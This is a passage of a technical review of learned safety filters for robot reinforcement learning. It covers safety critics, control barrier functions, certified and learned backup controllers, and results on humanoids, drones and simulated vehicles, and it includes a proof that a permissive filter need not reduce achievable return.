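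Chen, Li and colleagues tested critics on a walking humanoid that they disturbed at random. In simulation on flat ground, after 2,000 training steps, the one-step discounted critic classed 49% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.2% for their critic. On a real humanoid, the figures were 45% and 20%. These critics predict the worst outcome under one fixed walking policy, which is easier than finding V. For a fixed policy, engineers can also record the outcomes and train a network to reproduce them, and this worked about as well as the team's method. Engineers can't do this for the safest policy, because it isn't known in advance.

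### What safety critics predict

A critic trained on the discounted equation predicts the lowest future g. If g is a distance, the critic can learn from near misses as well as from crashes. Some tasks signal only that a failure has happened, and for these many researchers train critics that predict the probability of failure. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes two examples. SQRL uses such a critic to constrain the task policy, and Recovery RL uses one but also trains a separate policy to take over when the risk is high.

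These critics normally discount future failures too. If a failure k steps away counts as γᵏ and a path that never fails counts as zero, the critic outputs the expected value of that score. With γ = 0.99, a certain failure 100 steps away scores 0.37, about the same as a 37% chance of failing immediately. The filter's threshold therefore mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it would come.

Sue and colleagues keep the ordinary summed reward, so standard algorithms can train the critic without modification, but they choose the reward so that the sign of the total separates safe states from lost ones. Each safe step earns between 0 and 1, depending on the distance to the failure set. The penalty for entering the failure set at step t is 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), which grows fast enough to cancel the discount, so even a distant failure outweighs all the rewards collected before it. The exact solution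 has its boundary at zero, but the learned one may not, so Sue and colleagues tune the threshold upwards. They tried the filter on two simulated systems and on a real soft robotic limb.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, remove the discount and make the critic binary. Its output b(s, a) is 1 if the action makes failure unavoidable and 0 otherwise. With i(s) = 1 inside the failure set and 0 outside it, the equation is

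b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) × min over a′ of b(s′, a′)

An action is unsafe if the system has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. The equation has several solutions. Setting b to 1 everywhere is one, since both sides then equal 1, but it is useless because the critic labels every action unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution describes a control-invariant set without failure states. The set may be smaller than the maximal safe set, but the system cannot reach it from any state that the critic labels unsafe.

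The network is trained with examples known to be safe, such as states near the upright position of a pendulum, to keep it away from the all-unsafe solution. These examples serve a similar purpose to the base set in a fixed filter but require no proof for a controller. The algorithm uses the equation to label the recorded transitions, trains the network until it reproduces all the labels, and repeats until the labels stop changing.

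On a pendulum with five possible torques, training with this critic produced fewer failures than training with a discounted one with γ = 0.9999. After training, the discounted critic reached perfect safety only with a high threshold, which left the policy fewer actions to choose from. The theorem requires the equation to hold in every state, but the algorithm checks it only on recorded transitions. Those recordings can cover most of the states of a pendulum, which has two state variables, but not most of the states of a humanoid.

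### Training from replayed data

Most critics learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the algorithm uses many times. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a method for robots with many joints, trains its critic in this way:

1. The robot acts in a simulator, and the algorithm stores each transition: the state s, the action a, the value g(s) and the next state s′.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of transitions. For each one, a second network called the actor proposes the safest action μ(s′) in the next state.
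3. It computes the target y = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), Q_old(s′, μ(s′)) }.
4. It adjusts the critic to bring Q(s, a) closer to y, and the actor to raise Q(s, μ(s)).

Q_old is the target network, a copy of the critic that is updated slowly to follow it. Without this copy, every adjustment of the critic would immediately change the targets, and errors could reinforce themselves. The actor replaces the maximum over actions in the Bellman equation, because a program can compare five torques one by one but cannot try every combination of 29 joint commands. Once trained, the actor can serve as a backup controller, although it has no proven guarantees.

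Suppose the buffer contains a transition in which the car started 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s and coasted for 0.1 seconds, ending 28 m away at the same speed. If the critic and the actor are already accurate, the actor proposes full braking from the new state and the critic returns 28 − 25 = 3 m. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.27 m, slightly above the true 3 m because of the discount. The transition is useful whether the task policy, a random policy or a human chose to coast, because it records the result of coasting in that state and the actor supplies the safe actions that follow.

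The choice of data still matters. As the task policy improves, it fails less often, and the buffer fills up with uneventful driving. The critic may then become less accurate on the states just before a crash. Zhang and colleagues keep a large buffer with old failures and near misses, and they let the actor control the robot for parts of some episodes so that the critic also trains on what happens after a rescue attempt. When they left out these rescue attempts in a simple test, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 84% on average and varied widely between training runs.

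The actor also searches for the action with the highest critic output, so if the critic overrates an action that is rare in the buffer, the actor will select it and pass the error into the critic's next targets. In the humanoid experiments, Zhang and colleagues therefore penalize the actor for deviating from the actions in the buffer.

### A network that corrects actions

A filter could search for the action closest to the proposed one whose safety value is high enough, but with 29 joints this search is slow. FAITH trains a third network, the correction network, to give the answer directly. It receives the state and the proposed action a_task and outputs a change, which the controller adds before it clips the result to the permitted range. With m as the margin and w as a weight, the loss for the executed action a is

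|a − a_task|² + w × max{ m − Q(s, a), 0 }

The first term penalizes changing the proposed action. The second is zero when the action passes the value check and otherwise grows with the shortfall. If the proposed action already passes, it is best left unchanged. Zhang and colleagues start with a network that barely changes the proposed actions, then increase w during training until the safety term dominates.

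The same loss works when no action passes. The second term is then positive for every action, so a large w pushes the network towards the action with the highest Q, which leads to the least severe failure. To see how close it gets, let a* be the action with the highest Q and a_w the one that minimizes the loss. The loss of a_w cannot exceed that of a*, and rearranging this inequality gives

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a_w) ≤ D²/w

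where D is the largest distance between two permitted actions. If there is one action that ranges from −1 to 1, then D = 2, and w = 100 limits the loss in predicted safety value to 0.04. The bound assumes a perfect correction network. It also helps only if g measures severity inside the failure set, for example as the depth to which a robot's arm enters a protected area.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a mass that moves along a line and must keep its position between −1 and 1, while its reward is highest outside those limits. Full braking is the safest policy, so they could compare the learned filter with the exact solution. From every start where the optimal controller could keep the mass within the limits, the learned filter did so too, and the return was within 1% of the optimum. From the other starts, the mass overshot by as little as it did under the optimal controller.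 This is direct evidence that a learned filter can block little more than safety requires, though only in a system with two state variables. The result also depended on the weight w, and almost every episode failed at a quarter of the chosen maximum for w.

The humanoid experiments use a simulated Unitree G1 robot with 29 joints. The robot must keep its whole body out of protected areas that represent people, which it detects with 64 simulated laser beams. In the Walking-Avoid task, it follows a velocity command that may lead it into one of these areas. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,096 episodes per method to compare FAITH with a simpler filter whose caution can be adjusted. The simpler filter corrects only the velocity command and treats the robot as a point that moves exactly as commanded.

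| Method in Walking-Avoid | Safe episodes | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Simple filter, cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Simple filter, bolder setting | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

A safety rate of 99.95% means two failures in 4,096 episodes. FAITH kept 97% of the return the robot achieved without a filter. At its cautious setting, the simple filter was equally safe but earned 8% less than FAITH. At its bolder setting, it earned almost the same but failed about 12 times. The comparison favours FAITH somewhat, because its task policy trained with the filter in place and the simple filter's did not. In the two smaller test environments, FAITH's return fell when its task policy trained without the filter, so the advantage on the humanoid doesn't come from the critic alone.

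In the Push-Avoid task, the robot is pushed at the start of each episode. FAITH was safe in 85.5% of episodes and the best simple filter in 84.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. FAITH's return was much lower, at 80 against 116, because the robot often let itself fall away from the protected area. Falling did not count as a failure in this task. A designer writing a backup controller by hand would probably try to keep the robot upright, and might not think of a deliberate fall. The robot learned this behaviour from g and the training data, and a penalty on hard contacts led it to protect its head and hands. The same controller also ran on a real G1 next to obstacles resembling cardboard boxes, but only as a demonstration without failure statistics.

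Zhang and colleagues call the critic's output "a learned practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate", because the discount and the approximation errors can both shift the boundary. The correction network adds further error because it only approximates the search it replaces. In one test, however, on a simulated car that earns reward by circling, the network kept every episode safe, while the search, which picked the best of 1,025 sampled actions using the same critic, kept 97% safe and took 18 times as long. Perhaps the search sometimes found isolated actions that the critic overrated.

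### A quadratic program with learned derivatives

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, keep the quadratic program of a control barrier function but learn everything in it from transitions. One network estimates V. Another estimates how fast V changes under an action u. If the dynamics are linear in the action, this rate is too, and Kim and Kim write it as

rate(s, u) = p(s) · u − [max over u′ of p(s) · u′] + b(s)

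The network outputs p(s), which measures the effect of each part of the action, and b(s), the rate under the safest action. For the braking car without a discount, p is v/8 and b is zero, which gives the rate v(u/8 − 1) from above. The filter then chooses the permitted action closest to u_task that satisfies

rate(s, u) ≥ −α V(s)

At a steady 20 m/s, with α = 1 and exact values, this filter starts braking 45 m from the wall. Under the same rule, the filter with the gentle fixed backup starts at 70 m. A larger α allows later and harder braking, and the user can change α without retraining.

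No actor is needed, because the best action follows directly from p(s). Most recorded actions were not the safest ones, so the training target for V adds back the amount by which the recorded action fell short of the best. Kim and Kim also use a per-step discount factor that rises from about 0.90 to 0.9999 during training. In their plots, the learned values closely matched the exact solution for a mass that had to stay within fixed limits, with time steps from 0.1 down to 0.005 seconds.

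An error in the networks can leave the quadratic program without a solution, in which case the filter takes the action that raises the estimated V fastest. After training, the program never lacked a solution in a million calls on three simpler systems. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it lacked one in 0.23% of calls. Hopper's motion changes abruptly whenever its foot lands, which violates the smoothness that the theory assumes. This rate does not measure how often the robot fell, and even when the program has a solution, the action it returns may be unsafe if the critic is wrong.

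Kim and Kim also trained task policies with the filter in place. According to their learning curves, these policies failed much less often and reached higher rewards than those trained with the comparison methods, which included an ordinary algorithm without a filter and one that penalizes cost. A version of the filter that switched to the safest action whenever V fell below 0.2 did worse on these unstable machines. Because the filter learns during the same trials, it reduces failures in training but doesn't eliminate them.

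### A critic with a short horizon

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) ask the narrower question of whether a four-legged robot will stay on its feet for the next H steps. They label each recorded state 1 if the robot stayed up for those steps and 0 if it fell, then train the critic to predict the label by ordinary classification, without a discounted Bellman equation. Falls further in the future count for less, since a better action might still have prevented them. An extra loss term discourages the critic's output from dropping quickly along safe paths, so that it behaves more like a control barrier function.

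The labels describe what happened under the policies that collected the data. A state from which those policies fell counts as unsafe even if a better policy could have recovered, and a fall just beyond the horizon doesn't count. The critic therefore doesn't approximate the maximal safe set, but every recorded state has a definite label. Because falls become rare as the policy improves, Ju and colleagues store them separately and draw 80% of each training batch from the unsafe examples.

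They train five critics and average the most pessimistic 40% of their predictions. The filter approximates the critic's output as a linear function of the action near the proposed one, which leaves a single constraint k · u ≥ c. Here k is the direction in which the output rises fastest. The corrected action then follows from a formula, without a solver:

u = u_task + k × max{ c − k · u_task, 0 } / (|k|² + σ²/w)

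The number σ measures how much the five critics disagree, and w is a fixed weight. More disagreement makes the correction smaller, which seems odd for a safety mechanism, although the pessimistic average has the opposite effect. With the paper's weight of 1,000, the reduction is slight unless k is small.

Ju and colleagues compared their critic with an existing fall predictor, SafeFall, by pushing a simulated robot on flat and uneven ground. On flat ground, their critic first warned of a fall an average of 30 steps (about 0.6 seconds) ahead, compared with 12 steps (about 0.24 seconds) for SafeFall. It missed 8% of unsafe episodes, compared with 17% for SafeFall, but raised a false alarm in 7% of safe episodes, compared with 2%. On uneven ground, it missed 18% of unsafe episodes and SafeFall missed 25%. The paper also reports overall accuracies of around 60% for both predictors, which are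 inconsistent with these error rates, so the absolute figures deserve some caution.

Robots with the new filter completed more episodes than robots with no filter or with a learned control barrier function, under both random pushes and noisy actions. The best horizon in these tests was 25 steps, or half a second, although the published list of settings gives 5. With 50 steps, performance tended to fall, as the critic became harder to train and intervened too often. All these tests were in simulation.

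## Learned components around a certified backup

A third approach keeps a certified backup and uses learning to make the filter more permissive. The safety proof relies on parts that don't depend on what was learned.

PS2-RL, Yun and colleagues' method, applies this idea to the backup control barrier function. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) gives two typical hand-written backups for such a filter: a lane-keeping controller, and a controller that pulls the system towards a chosen recovery region. PS2-RL keeps a certified linear controller inside the base set. Outside it, a neural network called the safe-arrival policy steers the system towards the base set. Yun and colleagues train this network first and then freeze it, so the backup stays fixed while they train the task policy.

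### Why the network needs no certificate

The network has the same role as van Wijk and colleagues' expanding controller, which needs no certificate and can at worst shrink the recoverable set to the base set. The invariance proof still applies because a frozen network always gives the same action in the same state, so a backup restarted partway along its path continues along that path.

Suppose the designers of the braking car replace its gentle backup with a network that brakes at 7 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car now needs 28.6 m to stop instead of 50 m, so the filter lets it drive much closer to the wall. Suppose also that training went wrong and the network accelerates between 24 and 26 m/s. A simulated car that starts at 25 m/s or faster then never stops. The rollout check fails at all these speeds, so the filter keeps the car below 24 m/s even on an empty road. The fault makes the filter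 more conservative but not less safe. A safety critic with a similar fault might output a high value for a car travelling at 25 m/s just in front of the wall, and a value check would then accept a fatal action.

The guarantee requires the system to start in the recoverable set. Yun and colleagues ensure this in their experiments by simulating the backup from each candidate starting state and discarding those from which it fails.

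The quadratic program also needs the derivatives of the rollout, which the proof assumes exist. This assumption is less certain to hold, because the backup's action can jump where control switches from the network to the linear controller.

### The safe-arrival value function

The filter simulates the backup for a fixed time T, so a backup that reaches the base set sooner can recover more states. Yun and colleagues therefore train the network to maximize a value that depends on the arrival time:

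Q(s, a) = β^N if the system safely reaches the base set in N steps, and 0 otherwise

Here the system takes action a first and then follows the network, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value is zero if the system enters the failure set before arriving or never arrives. It can also be read as the probability of arriving before a random deadline, which falls at each step with probability 1 − β.

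For the car, let β be 0.99 and let the controller take ten steps a second. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, gentle braking at 4 m/s² ends in a crash and has value 0, while full braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 25 steps and has value 0.78. At 60 m, both are safe, but gentle braking takes 50 steps and has value 0.61. Training therefore favours full braking even where gentle braking would be enough, and the filter can then certify a speed of 20 m/s with a rollout of 2.5 seconds instead of 5.

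The value of acting optimally after the first step satisfies a Bellman equation. Let b(s) be 1 inside the base set and 0 elsewhere, and let c(s) be 1 in states that belong to neither the base set nor the failure set, and 0 elsewhere. Then

Q(s, a) = b(s) + β c(s) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The update is a contraction, so the equation has a single solution and standard algorithms can learn it. The discount does not shift the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states, although it can for the discounted safety value V. In a deterministic system, the exact value is positive wherever safe arrival is possible and zero everywhere else, because β^N is positive for every finite N.

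A policy that maximizes this value in every state takes the fastest safe route to the base set, and no other policy has a larger recoverable set for the same base set and T. A trained network only approximates this policy, and it gets little feedback at first because an untrained policy rarely reaches a small base set. Yun and colleagues therefore start training near the base set and move the starting states outwards as the network succeeds. Earlier methods reward the system at every step according to its distances from the target and the failure set. Yun and colleagues argue that this makes training sensitive to how the designer scales those distances.

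### Training the task policy through the filter

In the second phase, the quadratic program becomes the last layer of the task policy. The policy's network proposes an action, and the layer returns the closest action that satisfies the safety constraints. The simulator executes this corrected action, and the replay buffer stores it instead of the proposed one. To train the network, the algorithm computes the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the corrected action and backpropagates it through the quadratic program.

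When a drone is already climbing as fast as the filter allows, a proposal for more thrust hardly changes the corrected action. The network therefore gets almost no feedback about the excess thrust and learns from the directions in which the drone can still move freely. It learns to perform well with the filter in place, but little in its training teaches it to stay below the ceiling without the filter.

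Yun and colleagues prove that, with the layer attached, a sufficiently large network can approximate any continuous policy that satisfies the constraints. The layer leaves such a policy unchanged, and projecting two actions onto a convex set never moves them further apart, so the correction cannot make the approximation worse. An exact solution of the second phase is therefore the best policy this backup can certify. A better safe policy may exist that passes through states from which the backup cannot recover.

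### Results on two tracking tasks

In both simulated tasks, the system is given a path that deliberately leaves the safe region, and the policy must follow that path as closely as it safely can. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times with different random seeds and ran 1,000 test episodes per trained policy.

The first system is a simple vehicle described by its sideways position, speed and heading. Its target path weaves 2.5 m to each side of the lane's centre, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 m of the centre and keep its heading within 60° of the lane's direction. The hand-designed backup is the linear controller from the base set, applied everywhere. With a one-second rollout, it could recover 23% of the states on a dense test grid. The learned backup could recover 33%, including 99% of the states that the linear controller could recover.

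The percentages are low partly because of how the test is designed. The base set contains only speeds close to 5 m/s, while the grid extends to 12 m/s and the vehicle can change its speed by at most 5 m/s in a second. At 12 m/s, no backup could bring the vehicle into the base set within the rollout. The choice of base set and rollout length therefore excludes these states, even though driving fast does not count as a failure in this task.

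The second system is a drone with ten state variables for position, velocity and orientation. Its task is to fly a vertical loop with a full flip in about two seconds. The top of the loop is at 3.5 m, but the drone must stay below a ceiling at 3 m. Its hand-designed backup is an aggressive controller that damps the drone's motion and returns it to a hover. Yun and colleagues tested the backups on states near those that an unfiltered policy visits during the loop. The learned backup increased the share of recoverable states from 60% to 84% overall, and from 35.5% to 69.3% within 25 cm of the ceiling. The paper does not report how much these shares vary between training runs of the backup.

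The table compares the resulting policies. The errors are root-mean-square distances from the path, averaged over the middle half of the ten training runs.

| Method | Vehicle: sideways error | Vehicle: safe episodes | Drone: position error | Drone: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
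| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Other control barrier functions | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| No filter, high penalty for failure | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| No filter, low penalty for failure | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| No filter, adaptive penalty (λ) | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the learned backup, because everything else in the method is the same. The vehicle's improvement is larger than it looks, because even a vehicle that followed the path perfectly inside the lane and otherwise stayed at its edge would have a sideways error of about 0.35 m. The learned backup therefore removed about 70% of the avoidable error. The speed error rose from 0.43 to 0.80 m/s, but the reward penalizes sideways errors much more heavily than speed errors.

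The drone results show that a weak backup can greatly reduce tracking accuracy. With the hand-designed backup, PS2-RL tracked the loop less accurately than an unfiltered policy that received a large penalty for each failure. With the learned backup, PS2-RL had no failures and about half the unfiltered policy's tracking error.

The comparison with model predictive shielding is less informative about learned backups, because that method also used a learned recovery policy. Its task policy was trained without the filter, and its filter could only switch to the backup. Its failures on the vehicle task are surprising, because an exact rollout check should keep the system safe whenever it starts in a recoverable state. Yun and colleagues attribute the failures to rapid switching at the edge of the lane. Some episodes may also have started in states that PS2-RL's backup could recover from but the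 shielding method's backup could not, since all methods used the same procedure for choosing starting states.

Yun and colleagues trained another learned backup for the vehicle, with a three-second rollout, to see how close its recoverable set could come to the maximal safe set. At a speed of 5 m/s, the recoverable set covered 98.18% of the maximal safe set, which they computed numerically. This cross-section is probably favourable, since the base set is centred on the same speed. The tracking results above come from the version with a one-second rollout.

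### Removing the layer

Yun and colleagues tested what the safety layer contributes by removing it, after training, from the most accurate of the ten drone policies. The drone then went above the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by about half a metre on average. An operator therefore cannot use the layer only during training.

They also tested the unfiltered policy from which this training run had started, adding the layer only at test time. Every episode was safe, as the theorem predicts, but the fully trained policy's errors in position, velocity and orientation were 41% to 45% lower. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of training through the layer, because the fully trained policy also trained for another 1.5 million steps.

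The reported improvement implies a position error of about 0.91 m for the policy that received the layer only at test time, well below the 1.34 m for the policies that trained through the layer with the hand-designed backup. In this task, a better backup seems to have mattered at least as much as training with the filter in place, although this compares one selected run with a typical result from ten.

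### Computing cost and remaining assumptions

Training the backup took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the drone on one graphics processor. Training the task policy took 4.35 hours for the vehicle and 12.75 hours for the drone. In use, the whole calculation took 0.34 milliseconds per decision for the vehicle and 0.62 for the drone, which makes a decision every 20 milliseconds. When Yun and colleagues added two walls to the drone task, the number of constraints in the quadratic program rose from 110 to 312, but each decision took about a third longer. The drone again completed every episode safely.

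Machines with many more state variables could be a problem because the time needed to compute the rollout's derivatives grows with the cube of the number of variables. A humanoid with 58 variables would need nearly 200 times as many operations for this step as the drone. Cubic growth is still far slower than the exponential growth of a grid, and Yun and colleagues suggest a way to compute the derivatives with less computation. They have not tested their method on systems with more than ten state variables.

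The guarantee also requires a known, deterministic model and exact knowledge of the state. A differentiable simulator could replace the written equations, but the constraints would then be linear approximations, and the filter would need an extra margin to cover their error. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, perception-based constraints and hardware tests to future work.

### Learning the risk of a fixed backup

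The roles can also be reversed, so that the backup is given and the estimate of how likely it is to fail is learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces a method of this kind called SAILR. It needs no base set, and its theory requires no model of the dynamics. The backup only has to be reasonably safe from the system's starting states.

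Let F(s, a) be the probability that the system eventually fails if it takes action a in state s and then follows the backup, with later failures discounted by γ per step. Let F(s, backup) be the same quantity when the first action also comes from the backup. SAILR replaces a proposed action with the backup's if

F(s, a) − F(s, backup) > η

The left-hand side is the action's advantage, the standard reinforcement learning term for the difference between an action's value and the value of following a given policy. Here a positive advantage means extra risk. If the backup's risk is 2% and η is 0.1%, the filter accepts an action with a risk of 2.05% and rejects one with a risk of 3%.

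The relative threshold matters most where the backup is unreliable. If the backup has a 40% chance of failing, a filter that rejects every action with a risk above 5% might block everything, while SAILR still accepts any action about as safe as the backup. Wagener and colleagues see this as an advantage because the task policy can explore in states where the backup can't help. On a real machine it can also be a weakness, because if the backup is certain to fail, the filter accepts every action, including those that would make the crash worse.

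The system's total risk under the filter equals the backup's risk from the start plus the discounted sum of the advantages of the actions it takes. Each accepted action adds at most η, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ). With a learned estimate F̂ in place of F, Wagener and colleagues prove that

risk with the filter ≤ F̂(start, backup) + (η + σ)/(1 − γ)

The estimate's inconsistency, σ, is the largest amount, over all safe states and actions, by which F̂(s, a) falls below the risk that F̂ predicts one step later. If F̂ is exact, σ is zero. If F̂ can be wrong by up to δ anywhere, σ can be as large as (1 + γ)δ.

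This condition is very hard to meet. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0, an estimation error of 0.001 can add almost 20 percentage points to the bound. To keep the added risk below 1%, the estimate must be accurate to within about 0.00005 for every state and action, which nobody can verify for a neural network on a complex machine. The discount weakens the guarantee further, since a failure after 500 steps counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one.

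A pessimistic risk estimate doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the network outputs a risk of 0.99 for every action in every state. This estimate is consistent, so σ is zero. But no action looks riskier than the backup's, so the filter never intervenes. The theorem remains true only because its bound on the risk is then at least 99%.

The guarantee can therefore still depend on learning even when the backup is fixed. PS2-RL simulates what its backup will do, so the filter permits less if the backup is badly trained. SAILR relies on an estimate of its backup's behavior, and a bad estimate can reduce safety. With an accurate model, the designer can compute F by simulation and avoid most of the estimation error.

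### Learning to do without the filter

SAILR also differs in training the task policy to avoid interventions. When the filter intervenes, the backup takes over the real system, but the learning algorithm records the end of the episode and a reward of −1. Wagener and colleagues intend the task policy to run without the filter after training. Their bound on its risk is the one above plus a term ε for how far training falls short of the optimum.

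This works only if the policy can avoid an intervention in every state. The relative threshold ensures that it can, because the lowest estimated risk among the actions is never higher than the backup action's. If a rule sometimes blocks every action, the policy may choose to collect rewards on the way to an intervention it can't avoid.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. A point robot earned rewards for moving quickly around a circle but had to stay in a region smaller than the circle. Its backup braked to a stop. A two-legged runner had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. In both tasks, SAILR caused far fewer failures during training than methods based on a cost budget, with a difference of a factor of ten or more on the runner. The point robot's filter worked both with a learned estimate and with simulations of the backup, even when the simulation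 model was inaccurate. Most of these experiments used a stricter cost that rises as the robot approaches failure, which made the filter more cautious than in the basic definition.

For the runner, Wagener and colleagues also tried a simple rule that predicted the height only one step ahead. It prevented every failure during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once they removed the filter. They suspect that the rule sometimes blocked every available action. A policy trained with a rule that predicted several steps ahead remained safe without the filter.

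They also bound the cost in task performance. Let P be the (discounted) probability that the filter would ever intervene against some good reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the trained policy's return falls short of the reference policy's by at most

2P/(1 − γ) + ε

The highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ). If the filter would intervene in 1% of the reference policy's runs, the loss is at most 2% of that maximum, plus ε. If it would intervene in half of them, the bound allows the entire return to be lost. Wagener and colleagues prove that, among the rules that achieve the lowest possible risk from the start, the one based on the safest possible policy leaves the task policy the most freedom before an intervention. A weak backup can therefore reduce performance even when its risk is known exactly.

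## Whether a safety filter costs task performance

Many researchers believe that a safety filter makes a learned policy worse. Oh and colleagues cite published claims that hard safety constraints disturb learning and limit the return a policy can eventually reach. Another complaint is that a task policy unaware of the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions near the edge of the safe set, and the filter's repeated overrides make the machine's motion jerky.

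Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained and used with a sufficiently permissive safety filter can, in the long run, reach the same return as the best policy that never fails.

### The filtered decision process

For each state s in the maximal safe set, let A_safe(s) be the actions that are certain to keep the system in that set. A filter is a function φ that turns the proposed action a into the executed action φ(s, a). Oh and colleagues call it perfect if

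1. φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposed action a, and
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

They then treat the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered decision process, the agent may propose any action, but the next state and the reward are those of φ(s, a). When the braking car is 25 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, every proposal, including acceleration, leads to full braking and earns the reward for full braking.

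The filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process without a safety constraint. If training starts in the maximal safe set, condition 1 keeps the system there, whatever actions the learner proposes. An algorithm proven to converge on ordinary processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one, provided its other requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.

It is less obvious that the filter leaves the best achievable return unchanged. Let W(s) be the highest expected discounted return from state s. In the filtered process,

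W(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E W(s′) ], where s′ results from φ(s, a)

For an agent that may only choose safe actions,

W(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ E W(s′) ], where s′ results from a

By condition 1, φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every action a, and by condition 2, every action in A_safe(s) is φ(s, a) for some a. Both maxima therefore cover the same executed actions, so the two equations are the same. Because of the discount, this equation has only one solution, so the best returns are equal. A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered process is then also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as it is used with the same filter.

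The filter has to stay in place after training because the policy was never penalized for proposing unsafe actions and may still propose them. The PS2-RL drone, for example, rose above its ceiling in every episode once Yun and colleagues removed the safety layer. The theorem only partly resolves the complaint about jerky driving. A policy trained with the filter is rewarded for the actions that are executed, so it learns to avoid oscillation if oscillation lowers the reward. Otherwise, an optimal policy may still drive jerkily.

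### A filter that protects a smaller set

The proof depends on permissiveness in two places. Condition 2 keeps every action in A_safe(s) available to the agent. Using the maximal safe set ensures that A_safe(s) contains every action a safe policy could take, because once the system leaves that set, no policy can rule out a failure.

If the filter instead protects the recoverable set of a fixed backup, training is still free of failures and the algorithm still converges, but to the best policy that stays inside the recoverable set. With its gentle backup, the braking car stops at the wall 1.25 seconds later than necessary, no matter how long the task policy trains. There is no loss if the best safe policy never leaves the recoverable set.

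A quadratic-program filter can reduce return more than a switching filter with the same recoverable set, because the quadratic program also limits how fast the system may approach the edge of that set.

The theorem also assumes that the filter doesn't change. Kim and Kim's filter learns at the same time as the task policy, so the policy's effective environment keeps changing, and the convergence argument doesn't apply until the filter stops changing.

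### Slower learning

Even a perfect filter can slow learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many unsafe proposals then lead to the same executed action and the same return, which the paper calls action aliasing. If the filter requires braking of at least 4 m/s², proposals to accelerate, to coast or to brake at 2 m/s² all produce braking at 4 m/s². The algorithm cannot tell from the outcomes that the last proposal was the closest to being safe.

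The effect depends on where the filter is placed during training. If it is part of the environment, as in the theorem, the critic has to learn from experience that these proposals are equivalent. If it is the last layer of the policy, as in PS2-RL, the gradient is zero in directions that change only how far a proposal overshoots the limit. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. The result holds for any set of safe actions the filter uses, so it also covers conservative filters. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies this arrangement could match or outperform the other.

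When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. If the filter satisfies condition 2, the penalty doesn't reduce the best achievable return, because an optimal policy can propose the corrected actions itself and avoid the penalty. The penalty also discourages repeated overrides, which filtering alone doesn't do.

### Two filters in Safety Gymnasium

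Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The robot is a small car with two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel. In the Goal task, it earns reward for approaching and reaching a fixed goal, but must not hit any of four pillars or cross the square wall around the area. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle, again without crossing a square wall. The policy receives 72 sensor readings in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to compute a safety value on a grid.

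They first trained a fallback policy and a safety value function by reinforcement learning, then used these networks in two filters, one with a value check and one with a rollout check. The rollout check simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback and accepts the proposed action only if the car stops safely within that time. A speed below 0.01 m/s counts as a stop.

The rollout check is valid here even though nobody certified the fallback network. A stopped car stays where it is, and the pillars and walls don't move, so the stopped states form a base set whose controller does nothing. As in PS2-RL, a badly trained fallback makes the filter more conservative but not less safe. The fallback learned to slow down near obstacles or to turn on the spot until they were out of sight, although Oh and colleagues had not trained it to stop. The argument also needs an accurate simulation, which is easy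 to provide because the car is simulated. The argument would not apply to a drone, which falls when its motors stop, or to a car in moving traffic.

The task policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without safety constraints. One baseline used SAC without a filter and ended each episode at the first violation. The other used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which works with a cost budget. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

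Training with the rollout check produced no violations in either task. The value check allowed some because of errors in the network, but fewer than either baseline had. CPO had the most violations in Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most in Circle.

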